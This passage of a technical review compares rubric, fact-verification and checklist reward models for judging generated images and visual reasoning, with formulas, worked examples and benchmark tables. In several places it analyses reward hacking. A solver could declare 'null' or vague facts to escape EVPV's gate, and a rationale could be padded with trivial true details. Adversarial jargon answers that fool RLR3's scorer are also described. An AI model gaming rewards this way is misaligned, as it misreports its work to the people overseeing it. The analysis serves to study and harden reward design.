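*RubricRM* includes the comparison that is missing here. The model, also called RubricRM, reads the prompt and both images, chooses three to five criteria and gives each a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 100%. It then scores each image *k* from 0 to 4 on every criterion and prefers the one with the higher weighted sum:

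$$S_k=\sum_i w_i\,s_{i,k}$$

For the cups prompt, the weights might be 40% for the number of cups, 30% for the wooden table and 30% for the overall finish. Image A, with three cups on a table that looks like plastic, might score 4, 1 and 3. Image B might score 1, 4 and 3. The weighted totals are 2.8 for A and 2.5 for B, so the model ranks A higher.

RubricRM's weighted total is easy to check by hand, unlike the Thinking Reward Model's score. In one published example, the prompt is for a flooded cranberry bog with geese flying in a V, and the four criteria have weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20%. One image scores 4 on every criterion, for a total of 4.00. The other scores 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 1.10.

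The method is defined as giving each criterion its own description of what earns each score level. However, the printed instructions give one general scale for all criteria, from "failed" to "excellent", and the published examples contain no separate descriptions. A reader can therefore see that B got 1 out of 4 for its cups, but not what would have earned it a 2.

The developers trained one model for generation on 31,835 preference pairs and another for editing on 30,695. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the human preference for each pair, had it write a full rubric with scores, and discarded any rubric whose total scores favoured the wrong image. They then used supervised training on about half of the pairs to teach the models to reproduce the scored rubrics.

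The second stage is GRPO on the remaining pairs, about 15,000 per task. The teacher's rubric stays fixed and the model writes only the assessments and scores. Its reward compares the gap Δ between the two images on each criterion with the teacher's gap:

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\left(1-\frac{|\Delta_i^{\text{model}}-\Delta_i^{\text{teacher}}|}{8}\right)$$

The factor φ is 1 if both gaps favour the same image, 0.6 if only one of them is a tie, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images. In one training case, the teacher scored the images 4 and 2 for how well they showed the theme, and the model scored them 2 and 3. The model earned only about 0.06 out of 1 on that criterion, even though its overall preference was correct.

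Like R-Align's reward, this one depends on a reference, so if Gemini miscounted the cups, a judge that counted them correctly would lose reward.

### Rubrics against labels alone

To find out whether the rubrics matter, the *RubricRM* team trained the same base models on the same preference data with only the preferred image as the target. These are the accuracies for the 9-billion-parameter version, in per cent:

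| Benchmark | Before training | Labels only | Rubrics | Rubrics, then GRPO | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation | 66.9 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| GenAI-Bench, generation | 63.4 | 71.1 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| GenAI-Bench, verified pairs | 72.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | 64.4 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 74.9 |

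Training with rubrics beat training on labels alone in 11 of 12 comparisons across two model sizes, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. RationalRewards had no labels-only control, so this is the clearest evidence so far that learning to write an assessment helps a visual judge beyond what the labels teach. The rubric format may not be responsible, because the rubrics also carry knowledge from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. Ordinary explanations from Gemini might have helped as much.

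On generated images, the finished RubricRM beats UnifiedReward-Flex, the best earlier reward model in the team's tests, by 2.8 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2 but by only 0.7 on GenAI-Bench. The team didn't train a generator with RubricRM or report how often it still prefers the same image when the order of the two is swapped. The second omission matters because Bai and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, the model RubricRM starts from, changed its preference on 54.7% of editing pairs after a swap.

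### Criteria set before or after seeing the image

A judge that has seen both images can reach almost any verdict using reasonable criteria. In the cups example, RubricRM preferred A by 2.8 to 2.5. If it had weighted the cups at 30% and the table at 40%, and kept the same scores, B would have won by 2.8 to 2.5. Both sets of weights look sensible, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to object.

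Shifts of this size are ordinary. When the model wrote five rubrics for the same input, the weights of matching criteria differed by about ten percentage points. *RubricRM* describes this difference as small, but here it decides the outcome. In another test, three teacher models wrote rubrics for the same pairs with the same human preferences. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna shared at least half of the criteria on only 47.5% of pairs. *RubricRM* acknowledges that different valid criteria can support the same preference. A plausible rubric is therefore weak evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

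Scoring images one at a time is also a problem because the Thinking Reward Model may generate a question about the plastic-looking table in image A but none about the table in image B. The two scores would then be based on different sets of questions.

Tang and colleagues avoid both problems by writing the rubric from the prompt and the quality being assessed, before the judge sees the video. They argue that a rubric written afterwards could be too lenient on poor videos or too strict on good ones. Tang is also a lead author of the Thinking Reward Model, which takes the opposite approach. *RubricRL* likewise derives about ten criteria from the text prompt alone, and *MetaRubric* (2026) tells its rubric writer not to define requirements from the candidate answers.

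The argument for writing criteria after seeing each image is that nobody can list every defect in advance. A prompt for three red cups, for example, gives no reason to check whether a handle merges into the table. Human graders have the same problem, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift: their criteria depend on the outputs they see and may never settle completely. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added criteria after reading outputs, but questions whether these were real requirements or reactions to those particular outputs, a doubt that applies equally to a model.

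In a test of text judges, *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-8B write criteria from the question alone and then judge answers by them. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.04% without a rubric to 50.63%. In a sample of the wrong verdicts, a second model attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. Such rubrics made almost no difference for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These results show that writing criteria from the question alone can hurt a weak judge, but not that the same judge would do better by writing them after seeing the answers.

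Neither Bai and colleagues nor the *RubricRM* team reports the direct comparison for images, an ablation that fixes the rubric before the judge sees the image. RubricRM's rubrics are fixed during GRPO, but this is not the same test because the teacher wrote them with both images and the human preference in view. The Thinking Reward Model would suit such a test because part of its training taught it to score images against a supplied rubric. Its developers could give it criteria written from the prompt alone, or use the rubric for image A to score image B, and count how many preferences change.

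Several designs fall between the two extremes. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training with checklists drawn from sample answers produced better language models than training with checklists written from the instruction alone, by 2 to 3% on two of three tests. Sample answers reveal likely faults without tying the criteria to the answer being judged. *EnGRICH* (2026) shows its rubric writer both answers but hides which one people preferred, so the writer at least has no known verdict to justify.

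*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) splits the work between two models. GPT-5.4-Pro sees the image and writes the criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decides whether the image meets them. GPT-5.4-Pro can still pass on its impression of the image through the criteria it chooses, since a question about duplicated cups directs Gemini to look for them.

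The way they divide the criteria is more promising. Requirements from the prompt keep the same weights for every generator, and only the questions about defects vary with the image. For the cups prompt, the criteria for number, colour and the wooden table would be fixed in advance, so a judge that favoured image B could not give the missing cup less weight. It could still add a question about a misshapen handle.

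## EVPV-PRM: visual claims checked against facts taken from the image

Good criteria don't help if the judge misreads the picture. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EVPV-PRM, which checks claims about an image against facts that a separate model extracts from it. EVPV-PRM scores the reasoning steps in a model's solutions to questions about images, mostly mathematics problems with a diagram or table. It does not judge generated pictures.

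A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. EVPV, short for explicit visual premise verification, addresses the ambiguity of low step scores, which can mean that the reasoning is wrong, that the solver misread the image, or that the PRM did. High scores can also mislead. In one example, VisualPRM, an earlier PRM, rewarded a fluent step that relied on a cylindrical hole that was not in the figure.

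### From a declared fact to a reward

For each step, the solver must state one observable fact that the step relies on, such as "AB is perpendicular to CD". If the step needs nothing from the image, the solver writes "null".

The extractor, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, receives the image and the question but not the solution. It lists numeric readings, relations between parts of the figure, and the figure's overall structure, each with a confidence *κ* between 0 and 1. It runs once per question, and every candidate solution is compared with the same list.

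Simple rules then give each declared claim a support score *p*. For a claim that some length is *x*, where the extractor read *c*, the score is:

$$p=\begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } \dfrac{|x-c|}{\max(|x|,1)}<0.15\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Claims about relations and structure are scored by how far their words overlap with those of an extracted fact, multiplied by its confidence. A clear claim with no matching fact gets 0, and a claim too vague to classify gets 0.5. The reliability *r* of a solution with *M* claims is close to the geometric mean of their scores:

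$$r=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(10^{-6}+p_j)\Big)$$

A single unsupported claim therefore pulls *r* down sharply. A gate *α* converts *r* into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward for every step that declared a visual fact:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(r-0.5)}},\qquad R_t=\begin{cases}R_t^{\text{base}} & \text{if step } t \text{ declared null}\\ \alpha R_t^{\text{base}} & \text{if it declared a fact}\end{cases}$$

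The base reward comes from a second 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier. If the verifier assigns a step a probability *u* of being correct, the base reward is 2*u* − 1. To rank whole solutions, the method rescales the step rewards to between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean.

### One misread length

Wang and colleagues show a fact list for a cone on top of a cylinder. The cylinder has a radius of 3 cm (confidence 0.95) and a height of 8 cm (0.92), and the cone has the same radius and a height of 4 cm (0.88). Suppose the question asks for the volume, which is 72π + 12π = 84π cm³, and one solution misreads the cylinder's height as 6 cm. Suppose also that the verifier misses the mistake and gives every step a 90% chance of being correct.

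| Step | Declared fact | Support | Base reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radius is 3 | Radius is 3 cm | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| The cylinder's height is 6 | Height is 6 cm | 0 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| The cone's height is 4 | Height is 4 cm | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| The cylinder's volume is π × 3² × 6 = 54π | null | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The total is 54π + 12π = 66π | null | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

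The reliability is about 0.009 and the gate about 0.007. The algebra in the last two steps is correct but useless, because it starts from the wrong height. EVPV doesn't change the reward for those steps, so the solution is penalized only in its total score, which is 0.63. A solution based on correct readings of all three lengths would score 0.90. Without the gate, the two solutions would have the same score.

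The two correct readings lose almost all their reward as well, because *r* applies to the whole solution. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest a separate reliability score for each step.

The 15% tolerance is also loose for a labelled length. A solver that read the 8 as a 7 or a 9 would get full support, even though a height of 9 gives the wrong volume, 93π.

### What the facts add, and what the gate adds

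In VisualProcessBench, every solution step is labelled as correct or incorrect. EVPV-PRM reached a macro-F1 of 67.5% on this benchmark, compared with 62.0% for VisualPRM. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Wang and colleagues also added EVPV to six general VLMs acting as judges. All six improved overall, with gains ranging from 0.7 points for GPT-4o mini to 6.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B, although some got worse on individual parts of the benchmark.

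According to the published formulas, the gate can't have produced these gains, because it multiplies each step's reward by a positive number and the benchmark counts only whether the reward is positive or negative. The judges with EVPV also received the list of extracted facts, which probably explains the improvement. However, changing the gate's threshold moved EVPV-PRM's score between 66.7% and 67.5%, which should be impossible if only the sign counts, and the paper does not explain it.

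The gate can matter when the size of the rewards affects the result, as it does when choosing the best of eight solutions. The next table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over six benchmarks. These averages are calculated from the published benchmark scores because the paper's "overall" column is not their mean.

| Solver | One solution | Best of 8 by VisualPRM | Best of 8 by EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
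| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

EVPV-PRM's overall lead over VisualPRM is small except with the largest solver, and it varies by benchmark. On MathVista, EVPV-PRM leads by 6.5 to 9.6 points. On MathVerse-VO, where the whole problem is inside the image and careful reading should matter most, it trails by more than 6 points with the two smaller solvers and leads by 1 point with the largest.

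Wang and colleagues never remove the gate alone, but they do report results for a ranking that simply counts the steps with a positive reward, so that the gate has no effect. By the paper's overall scores, the usual ranking is only 0.7 to 1.0 points better, and part of that difference may come from the verifier's probabilities.

The ablations on VisualProcessBench give much stronger evidence for the facts:

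| What the verifier receives | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
| Image and a caption instead of facts | 63.4 |
| Image without facts | 62.1 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.8 |
| Facts without the image | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |
| Image and facts with parts dropped | 35.8 |

Without the facts, EVPV-PRM does no better than VisualPRM, and scrambled facts are worse than none. The collapse in the last row is puzzling. Wang and colleagues attribute it to missing evidence, but an empty list provides even less evidence and lowers performance by only 5.4 points.

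Another experiment changed a growing share of the fields in the fact list and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy fell steadily for every judge tested. This is direct evidence that the judgments depend on the written facts. Such evidence is still lacking for the rationales of visual reward models.

### Facts the solver does not declare

EVPV checks only the visual facts that the solver declares. To measure how often solvers fail to declare them, Wang and colleagues audited 415 solutions with 1,780 steps. Annotators judged that 1,305 steps needed the image, and for 77 of these (5.9%) the solvers had written "null" instead of declaring a visual fact. The rate was 10.6% for the 8-billion-parameter solver and 1.2% for the 38-billion-parameter solver, so Wang and colleagues conclude that declaring facts depends mainly on how well a solver follows instructions.

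The audit counts the steps that have no declaration. It doesn't test whether a declared fact is the one the step depends on, or whether the step relies on a second fact.

The solvers in the audit also had no incentive to leave facts out, because they weren't being trained on the reward. In the volume example, writing "null" beside the misread height would raise the solution's score from 0.63 to 0.90, level with the correct one. Vagueness would work nearly as well, since a claim too vague to classify gets 0.5, which would leave the gate at 0.92. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verifier reduces the incentive to misreport, but that helps only if the verifier detects the misreading, and EVPV was developed because verifiers often miss such errors. A solver trained on this reward could learn to declare less, so low omission rates before training are little evidence that omissions would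 stay rare.

### Turning the rationale into questions

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) checks a finished explanation without asking its writer to declare anything. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms a detail, and answers them from the image. The visual fidelity score is the share of "yes" answers. For the cups rationale, the questions might be "Does image A show three cups?" and "Does image B contain distorted lettering?". If GPT-4o answers correctly, one of the two answers is "yes" and the score is 0.5.

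He et al. tested the measure on explanations that three VLMs gave for their answers to visual questions. On average, it scored explanations for right answers 0.106 higher than those for wrong ones. The gap was only 0.011 for a text-only measure of plausibility, but a text-only measure of whether the explanation supports the answer did almost as well, with a gap of 0.100.

They then asked people who couldn't see the image to decide whether the VLM's answer was correct. On one of the two question sets, showing a quality score beside the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The score multiplied visual fidelity by contrastiveness, which measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. Visual fidelity alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only about 2 to 4 points. Accurate details evidently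 help readers more when they also rule out the other answers.

He et al. suggest using such scores in training, but the simple average would be easy to exploit, since a rationale with one invented detail and nine trivial true ones scores 0.9. EVPV's geometric mean would severely penalize both the invented detail and any true detail the checker wrongly rejected.

### Looking at the video again

A video judge usually receives a small sample of frames, so it may miss the moment that matters and still write about it. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets a 7-billion-parameter judge start with eight frames by default and request more while it reasons. To save memory, the judge keeps only recently requested frames and writes notes on what each batch showed.

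On the longest tenth of the videos in three benchmarks, VR-Thinker's preference accuracy was 2.9 to 5.2 points higher than that of UnifiedReward-Think, which can't request frames. Over all videos, the lead was 1.4 to 3.7 points. The overall lead is doubtful, because VR-Thinker scored 82.3% on GenAI-Bench and 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, exactly what UnifiedReward-Think's developers reported for their own model. The *VR-Thinker* team measured lower scores for UnifiedReward-Think.

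Replacing the requested frames with random ones from the same videos clearly reduced accuracy, so the choice of frames affects the verdict. But nothing checks what the judge writes about the frames. Its reward covers the format, the use of extra frames, and agreement with human labels, both overall and on each dimension. If the judge misdescribes a frame, the mistake can remain in its notes after the frame is gone.

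### Specialist models as evidence

A judge can receive measurements instead of more images. *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, by Do, Yoon and colleagues, presents AutoRater, which gives a VLM judge the outputs of up to six specialist models. One detects objects, one describes aesthetics, one measures the share of the image with visible artefacts, and one scores technical quality. For edits, one compares faces before and after, and another measures overall similarity to the source.

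The table shows each judge without specialists, then with all the specialists that applied. The first two columns give the percentage accuracy of the judge's choices between two images. The other columns give the correlation between the judge's ratings of single images and people's ratings.

| Judge | Edits, pairs | ImageReward, pairs | ImageReward, ratings | AIGIQA-30K, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
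| GPT-4o | 64.4 → 66.7 | 57.7 → 58.0 | 0.32 → 0.39 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2 → 74.6 | 61.8 → 60.8 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.64 → 0.66 |

The specialists improved the ratings, but they hardly helped GPT-4o choose between two generated images and made Gemini worse at both kinds of choice. Do and colleagues point out that none of the specialists directly judges which of two images is better. More evidence can also obscure the relevant part. In one example, GPT-4o chose the wrong edit of a portrait because it misjudged which one preserved the face. It chose correctly when given the face comparison, but chose the wrong edit again when given more specialists.

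Training the judge to use the evidence worked better. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, rose from 49.6% to 58.6% on the pairs of edits after training with the specialists' outputs, and to 54.3% after training without them. The training rationales came from a larger model that was given the human preference, so they are post hoc. AutoRater also treats the measurements as advice, so a judge could receive a low artefact score and still report artefacts without being penalised.

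### When the checker makes the same mistake

All these methods depend on a second reading of the image, which may be no better than the first. Annotators checked the output of EVPV's extractor on 534 questions and found that the image supported 82.2% of the extracted facts, and that the extractor had found 91.5% of the facts the solutions needed. Relations were the weakest category, with 73.8% supported.

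An extractor error affects all eight candidate solutions, because they share one fact list. If the extractor also read the cylinder's height as 6 cm, solutions with the wrong height would keep their reward and those with the correct height would lose it. Suppose a solver misreads 10% of lengths and the extractor misreads 17%. Both would misread the same length less than 2% of the time if their errors were independent, but the rate could be close to 10% if the same faint labels mislead both. Wang and colleagues report how often the extractor is wrong, but not how often it repeats the solver's mistake.

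Using different models for the solver and the extractor should make them less likely to share blind spots. The solvers came from the InternVL family, while the extractor and the verifier both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The verifier is therefore more likely than the solver to share the extractor's blind spots, and it also takes the extractor's facts as input.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, measured how well nine VLM judges notice a false visual claim. They added such a claim to a correct chain of reasoning and checked how often each judge scored the original higher. A judge that ignored the image could reach 50% by guessing. Averages over four datasets, two of them very small, ranged from 48% for Llama-3.2-Vision to 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. VisualPRM reached 85%, and GPT-4o, which answers the questions in the visual fidelity measure,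 reached 65%.

GPT-4o may do better on single questions than on whole chains of reasoning. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) cites evidence that a model which invents objects in a long caption will correctly deny they are there when asked directly. Results were also similar when He and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with either of two smaller open models. An error peculiar to GPT-4o is therefore less of a concern, but all three models could still misread the same difficult detail.

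### Claims with no fact to match

In the sentence "The warm light makes the scene inviting", a checker can compare the claim that the light is warm with the image, but not the claim that the scene is inviting. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, separates the two kinds of claim by asking whether a person could point to the thing itself or to visible evidence that justifies the claim. "The road is wet" passes this test if there are puddles, whereas "this suggests luxury" fails without very strong evidence.

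Judges of generated images have to assess both visible facts and matters of taste. Wang and colleagues use four dimensions in RationalRewards, three of which mostly involve things one can point to. The fourth, visual quality, includes visible flaws, such as a merged handle, but also matters of taste, such as whether the composition is pleasing. If a checker rejected every claim of taste, a judge trained on its decisions would learn to leave out reasons that often determine what people prefer, but if it accepted them all, the judge could fill its rationale with them.

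### Applying the check to generated images

No published study appears to have applied EVPV to rationales about generated images, and the method would need several changes first. In the cups example, EVPV's format can record the number of cups but not the judge's invented complaint about lettering. The complaint would score 0.5 if the system could not classify it. With a score of 0.95 for the cups, the gate would be about 0.87, so the judge would be penalized only slightly for the invention.

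The extractor would therefore need categories for colour, lettering and visual defects, a separate fact list for each image, and new training data. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B the correct solution when it wrote the training facts, which helped it identify what mattered and read the figure. A generated image has no such solution. The nearest substitute is the prompt, but it describes what the image should show, so an extractor that reads "three red cups" may report three cups when the image contains two. People would probably have to annotate a set of images, including flawed ones.

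Extracting a complete list of facts is also harder for a judge's rationale. A geometry problem depends on a few facts, so a claim missing from the list is suspicious, but a rationale can mention anything in a picture. A true remark about a reflection should not fail because the extractor overlooked it. Asking about each claim, as He and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Specialised tools could answer some of the questions. An object detector could count cups, and a text reader could extract lettering for ordinary code to compare with the prompt.

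MJ1 comes closest to this approach among judges that cover generated and edited images. It describes the images, lists claims from the two candidate outputs, marks whether each claim is consistent with its descriptions, and then evaluates and scores the outputs. Working in this order raised accuracy on image editing in Multimodal RewardBench 2 from 62.4% to 66.2% on a sample of 500 pairs, without any training. After training, MJ1 reached 77.0% on the whole benchmark, slightly above the 76.3% that Hu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Pro.

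But one model does all of this in a single text, so if it describes lettering that isn't there, it will confirm claims about that lettering. The claims it checks come from the candidate outputs, so nothing checks the judge's own later evaluation. Training rewards the format, the correct preference, and a preference that reverses when the outputs swap places, but it doesn't reward true descriptions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle earn the reward with text that is consistent but unrelated to the images.

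*Defake-o3* (2026) rewards the evidence itself, in a model that detects AI-generated images and explains its decisions. The model must locate each piece of evidence in the image, and a verifier scores it. Weak evidence brings a fixed penalty, while the bonus for good evidence is capped, so the model gains nothing by listing many doubtful defects. The same reward could discourage a preference judge from complaining about lettering that isn't there, because the judge would have to mark where the lettering is.

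## Checklist rewards: one criterion at a time, with little or no explanation

A judge that writes a long rationale has many chances to mention lettering that isn't there. Some reward systems instead split the standard into single criteria, fix these before the judge sees any output, and ask it for little more than a verdict on each. A formula then computes the reward from these verdicts, and a person can check each verdict separately.

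### Code for some criteria, a judge for the rest

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR3, a method developed at Huawei for training VLMs to answer questions about images. Suppose the question is how many red cups are on the table and what the table is made of. Several large commercial or open models receive the image, the question and the correct answer, and each drafts a list of criteria. Another model call merges the drafts and keeps the criteria that appear in most of them.

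If code can check a criterion, such as the number of cups, a language model extracts the number from the answer and a small program compares it with the correct one. The programs also handle text, times, lists and image coordinates. If a criterion needs interpretation, such as whether "timber" is an acceptable description of the table, the same language model compares the answer with a written reference and awards 0, 0.5 or 1. Code checks about 61% of the criteria.

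Yu and colleagues restrict what the language model sees, which they call minimal exposure. The extractor doesn't receive the correct number, because it could then copy "3" even when the answer gave no number, and the program would report a match. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model that could count the cups itself might credit the answer with a conclusion it doesn't state. They also rule out asking the extractor for an opinion, such as whether the answer describes the scene correctly, because the program would then only confirm that opinion.

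A judge that can't see the image can't check the answer or the rubric against it. If the answer mentions a spoon that isn't on the table and no criterion covers extra objects, the judge can't detect the error. If the models that wrote the rubric misidentified the table as plastic, the judge will mark down a correct answer.

In RLR3, the language model still writes a sentence or two of explanation on each criterion before it gives the credit or the extracted value. The model's own training rewards the credits and values but not the explanations.

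Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. With *s* as the score on a criterion, the reward is:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any essential score is below } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{if two or more essential scores are at least } 0.5 \text{ but below } 1\\ \sum_k w_k s_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the number of cups is an essential criterion with a weight of 3, and the material of the table is an additional one with a weight of 1. The answer "two cups on a wooden table" gets the material right but the number wrong, so it would earn 1 out of 4 from the sum alone. The first condition reduces this to 0. Answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages also get 0.

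Before applying this formula, RLR3 stretches the scores within each group of eight answers so that small differences count. If all eight pass a criterion with different scores, the worst gets 0.5 and the best gets 1. Taken literally, the formulas can then be very harsh. Suppose an answer must transcribe two essential labels and gets each 97% right, while the best transcriptions in the group are 99% right. Both of the answer's stretched scores are below 1, so it earns nothing.

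### The audit of false positives

The trained scorer was right on 95.0% of 3,148 criteria from 1,000 held-out examples, and it got every criterion right for 87.3% of the answers. The labels came from a vote among large models, so these figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

Yu and colleagues also built 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds. Some discussed the problem without reaching a conclusion, some were off topic, and some were wrong but plausible. The rest were adversarial, using tricks that had already fooled the scorer, such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon. The first column of figures below shows accuracy on ordinary answers, and the others show how often the scorer gave bad answers undeserved credit, all in per cent.

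| Version of the scorer | Ordinary answers | No conclusion | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Correct values visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No code, judge only | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The four versions are about equally accurate on ordinary answers, where the version without code scores highest. They differ more on the bad answers. Some of these differences, including the effect of the image on adversarial answers, are small enough to be chance, but the restrictions and the code all seem to help.

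One example shows a diagram of a power plant and asks which component makes steam from coal and water. The bad answer mentions "the main heat exchange vessel" but never names the boiler. The extractor found no answer, so the program gave 0. A judge working without code noted that the word "boiler" was missing, but accepted the description as matching a boiler's function and gave full credit.

Criteria checked by code can still receive undeserved credit. On adversarial answers, RLR3 gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria checked by code and on 13.7% of those left to the judge. In one of the attacks, the answer contains sound reasoning but selects the wrong result. If an extractor took the right value from the reasoning and passed it to the program, the program could not detect the mistake.

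RLR3's training gains are moderate. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5. Rewarding only the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three datasets, and RLR3 raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The rubrics added between 0.8 and 1.7 points, while the 4.7-point gain in the abstract is measured against the untrained model. Accuracy on a counting test rose from 87.3% to 93.2% with one dataset, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 80.0% to 76.4% with another. Yu and colleagues report no training run with the image or the correct values visible, so it is unknown whether minimal exposure contributed to these gains.

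### Questions written before the image exists

A generated image has no reference answer to check against, so the judge has to assess the image itself. In *RubricRL*, an early form of this approach, OpenAI's o4-mini selects ten criteria for each prompt. It then scores each image 1 or 0 on one criterion at a time, with instructions not to explain. The reward is the unweighted average of these scores. A generator trained with 1-or-0 scores reached 84.7% on GenEval, compared with 81.7% with graded scores. The judge agreed with human annotators in 94.8% of cases. But one weak generator didn't improve at counting (25.0% before training, 24.7% after), which *RubricRL* attributes to the judge miscounting overlapping objects in poor images.

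*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines a longer checklist with a preference reward. Before training starts, Gemini 3 Pro splits each of 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions, with an average of about 18 per prompt. Its only input is the prompt, so it can't tailor the questions to a particular image. Each question covers a single attribute, which the prompt must mention or imply.

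The questions form a graph. A benchmark called DSG had scored images this way since 2023, and Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, turned the method into a reward for training. A question about an object's colour depends on the question of whether the object is there. If the answer to the first question is "no", the system records "no" for the dependent ones without asking them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. For the cups prompt, the checklist might work like this, with "(no)" marking questions that the system skips:

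| Question | Depends on | A: three cups, plastic-looking table | B: two cups, wooden table | C: wooden table, no cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there cups? | – | yes | yes | no |
| 2. Are there exactly three cups? | 1 | yes | no | (no) |
| 3. Are the cups red? | 1 | yes | yes | (no) |
| 4. Is there a table? | – | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Is the table wooden? | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 6. Are the cups on the table? | 1, 4 | yes | yes | (no) |
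| Score | | 5/6 | 5/6 | 2/6 |

Without the dependencies, a judge could answer "yes" to question 3 for image C because something else in the image was red. The rule seems to matter in practice. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, a generator trained without it won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with it.

The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, is told to answer only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", without explanation. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, "irrelevant" counts as "no", so a generator can't gain by making a question impossible to answer.

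Images A and B tie, although people preferred A. Every question has the same weight, and there is no equivalent of RLR3's essential criteria. The preference reward has to separate the two images.

### What each reward contributes

The preference reward is a scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. Ban and colleagues tried two such models: one they trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare generated images, and PickScore, an older public model. They put the preference and checklist scores on a common scale and add them with equal weight. They also use a second checklist that penalises things the prompt didn't ask for, but only for prompts that leave little room for additions, such as a request for a logo with no background.

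The table shows how often FLUX.2-dev, a large open image generator, beat its untrained version after training with different rewards. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 made the comparisons. Figures are percentages, with the Arena preference model's result first and PickScore's second.

| Reward | Judged by Gemini | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference only | 50.7 / 46.1 | 41.7 / 51.7 |
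| Preference and checklist | 58.9 / 57.7 | 55.7 / 53.7 |
| Preference and both checklists | 64.2 / 58.1 | 56.1 / 61.1 |

Training on the checklist alone made the generator clearly worse overall, and its images lost detail. Training on preference alone gave no reliable improvement, because the images tended to stay appealing but omit things the prompt requested. Training on both beat the untrained generator on every reported score. *Arena-T2I Hard* found the same trade-off with FLUX.1-dev. Training on its checklist alone raised faithfulness to the prompt by 6.8% but lowered the PickScore by 2.5%, while training on both the checklist and PickScore raised the two measures by 10.5% and 3.5%. Replacing PickScore with a checklist about aesthetics gave slightly worse results and took about ten times the computation.

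Training with the preference reward and both checklists also raised FLUX.2-dev's rating in blind human votes on the Arena site, from 1133 to 1190. Averaging that model's weights with those of a second trained version brought the rating to 1202. On the usual Elo scale, this 69-point gain over the original means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The votes reflect the combined effect of the whole training method, so they don't show how much the checklists contributed. Ban and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran each experiment once and that no person audited the checklist questions.

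### How errors on single criteria add up

A judge that is right on 95% of criteria sounds reliable. But if an image has ten criteria and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is only about 60%:

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

The average score is more robust, because one wrong verdict moves it by only 0.1. Its standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{10}}\approx 0.07$$

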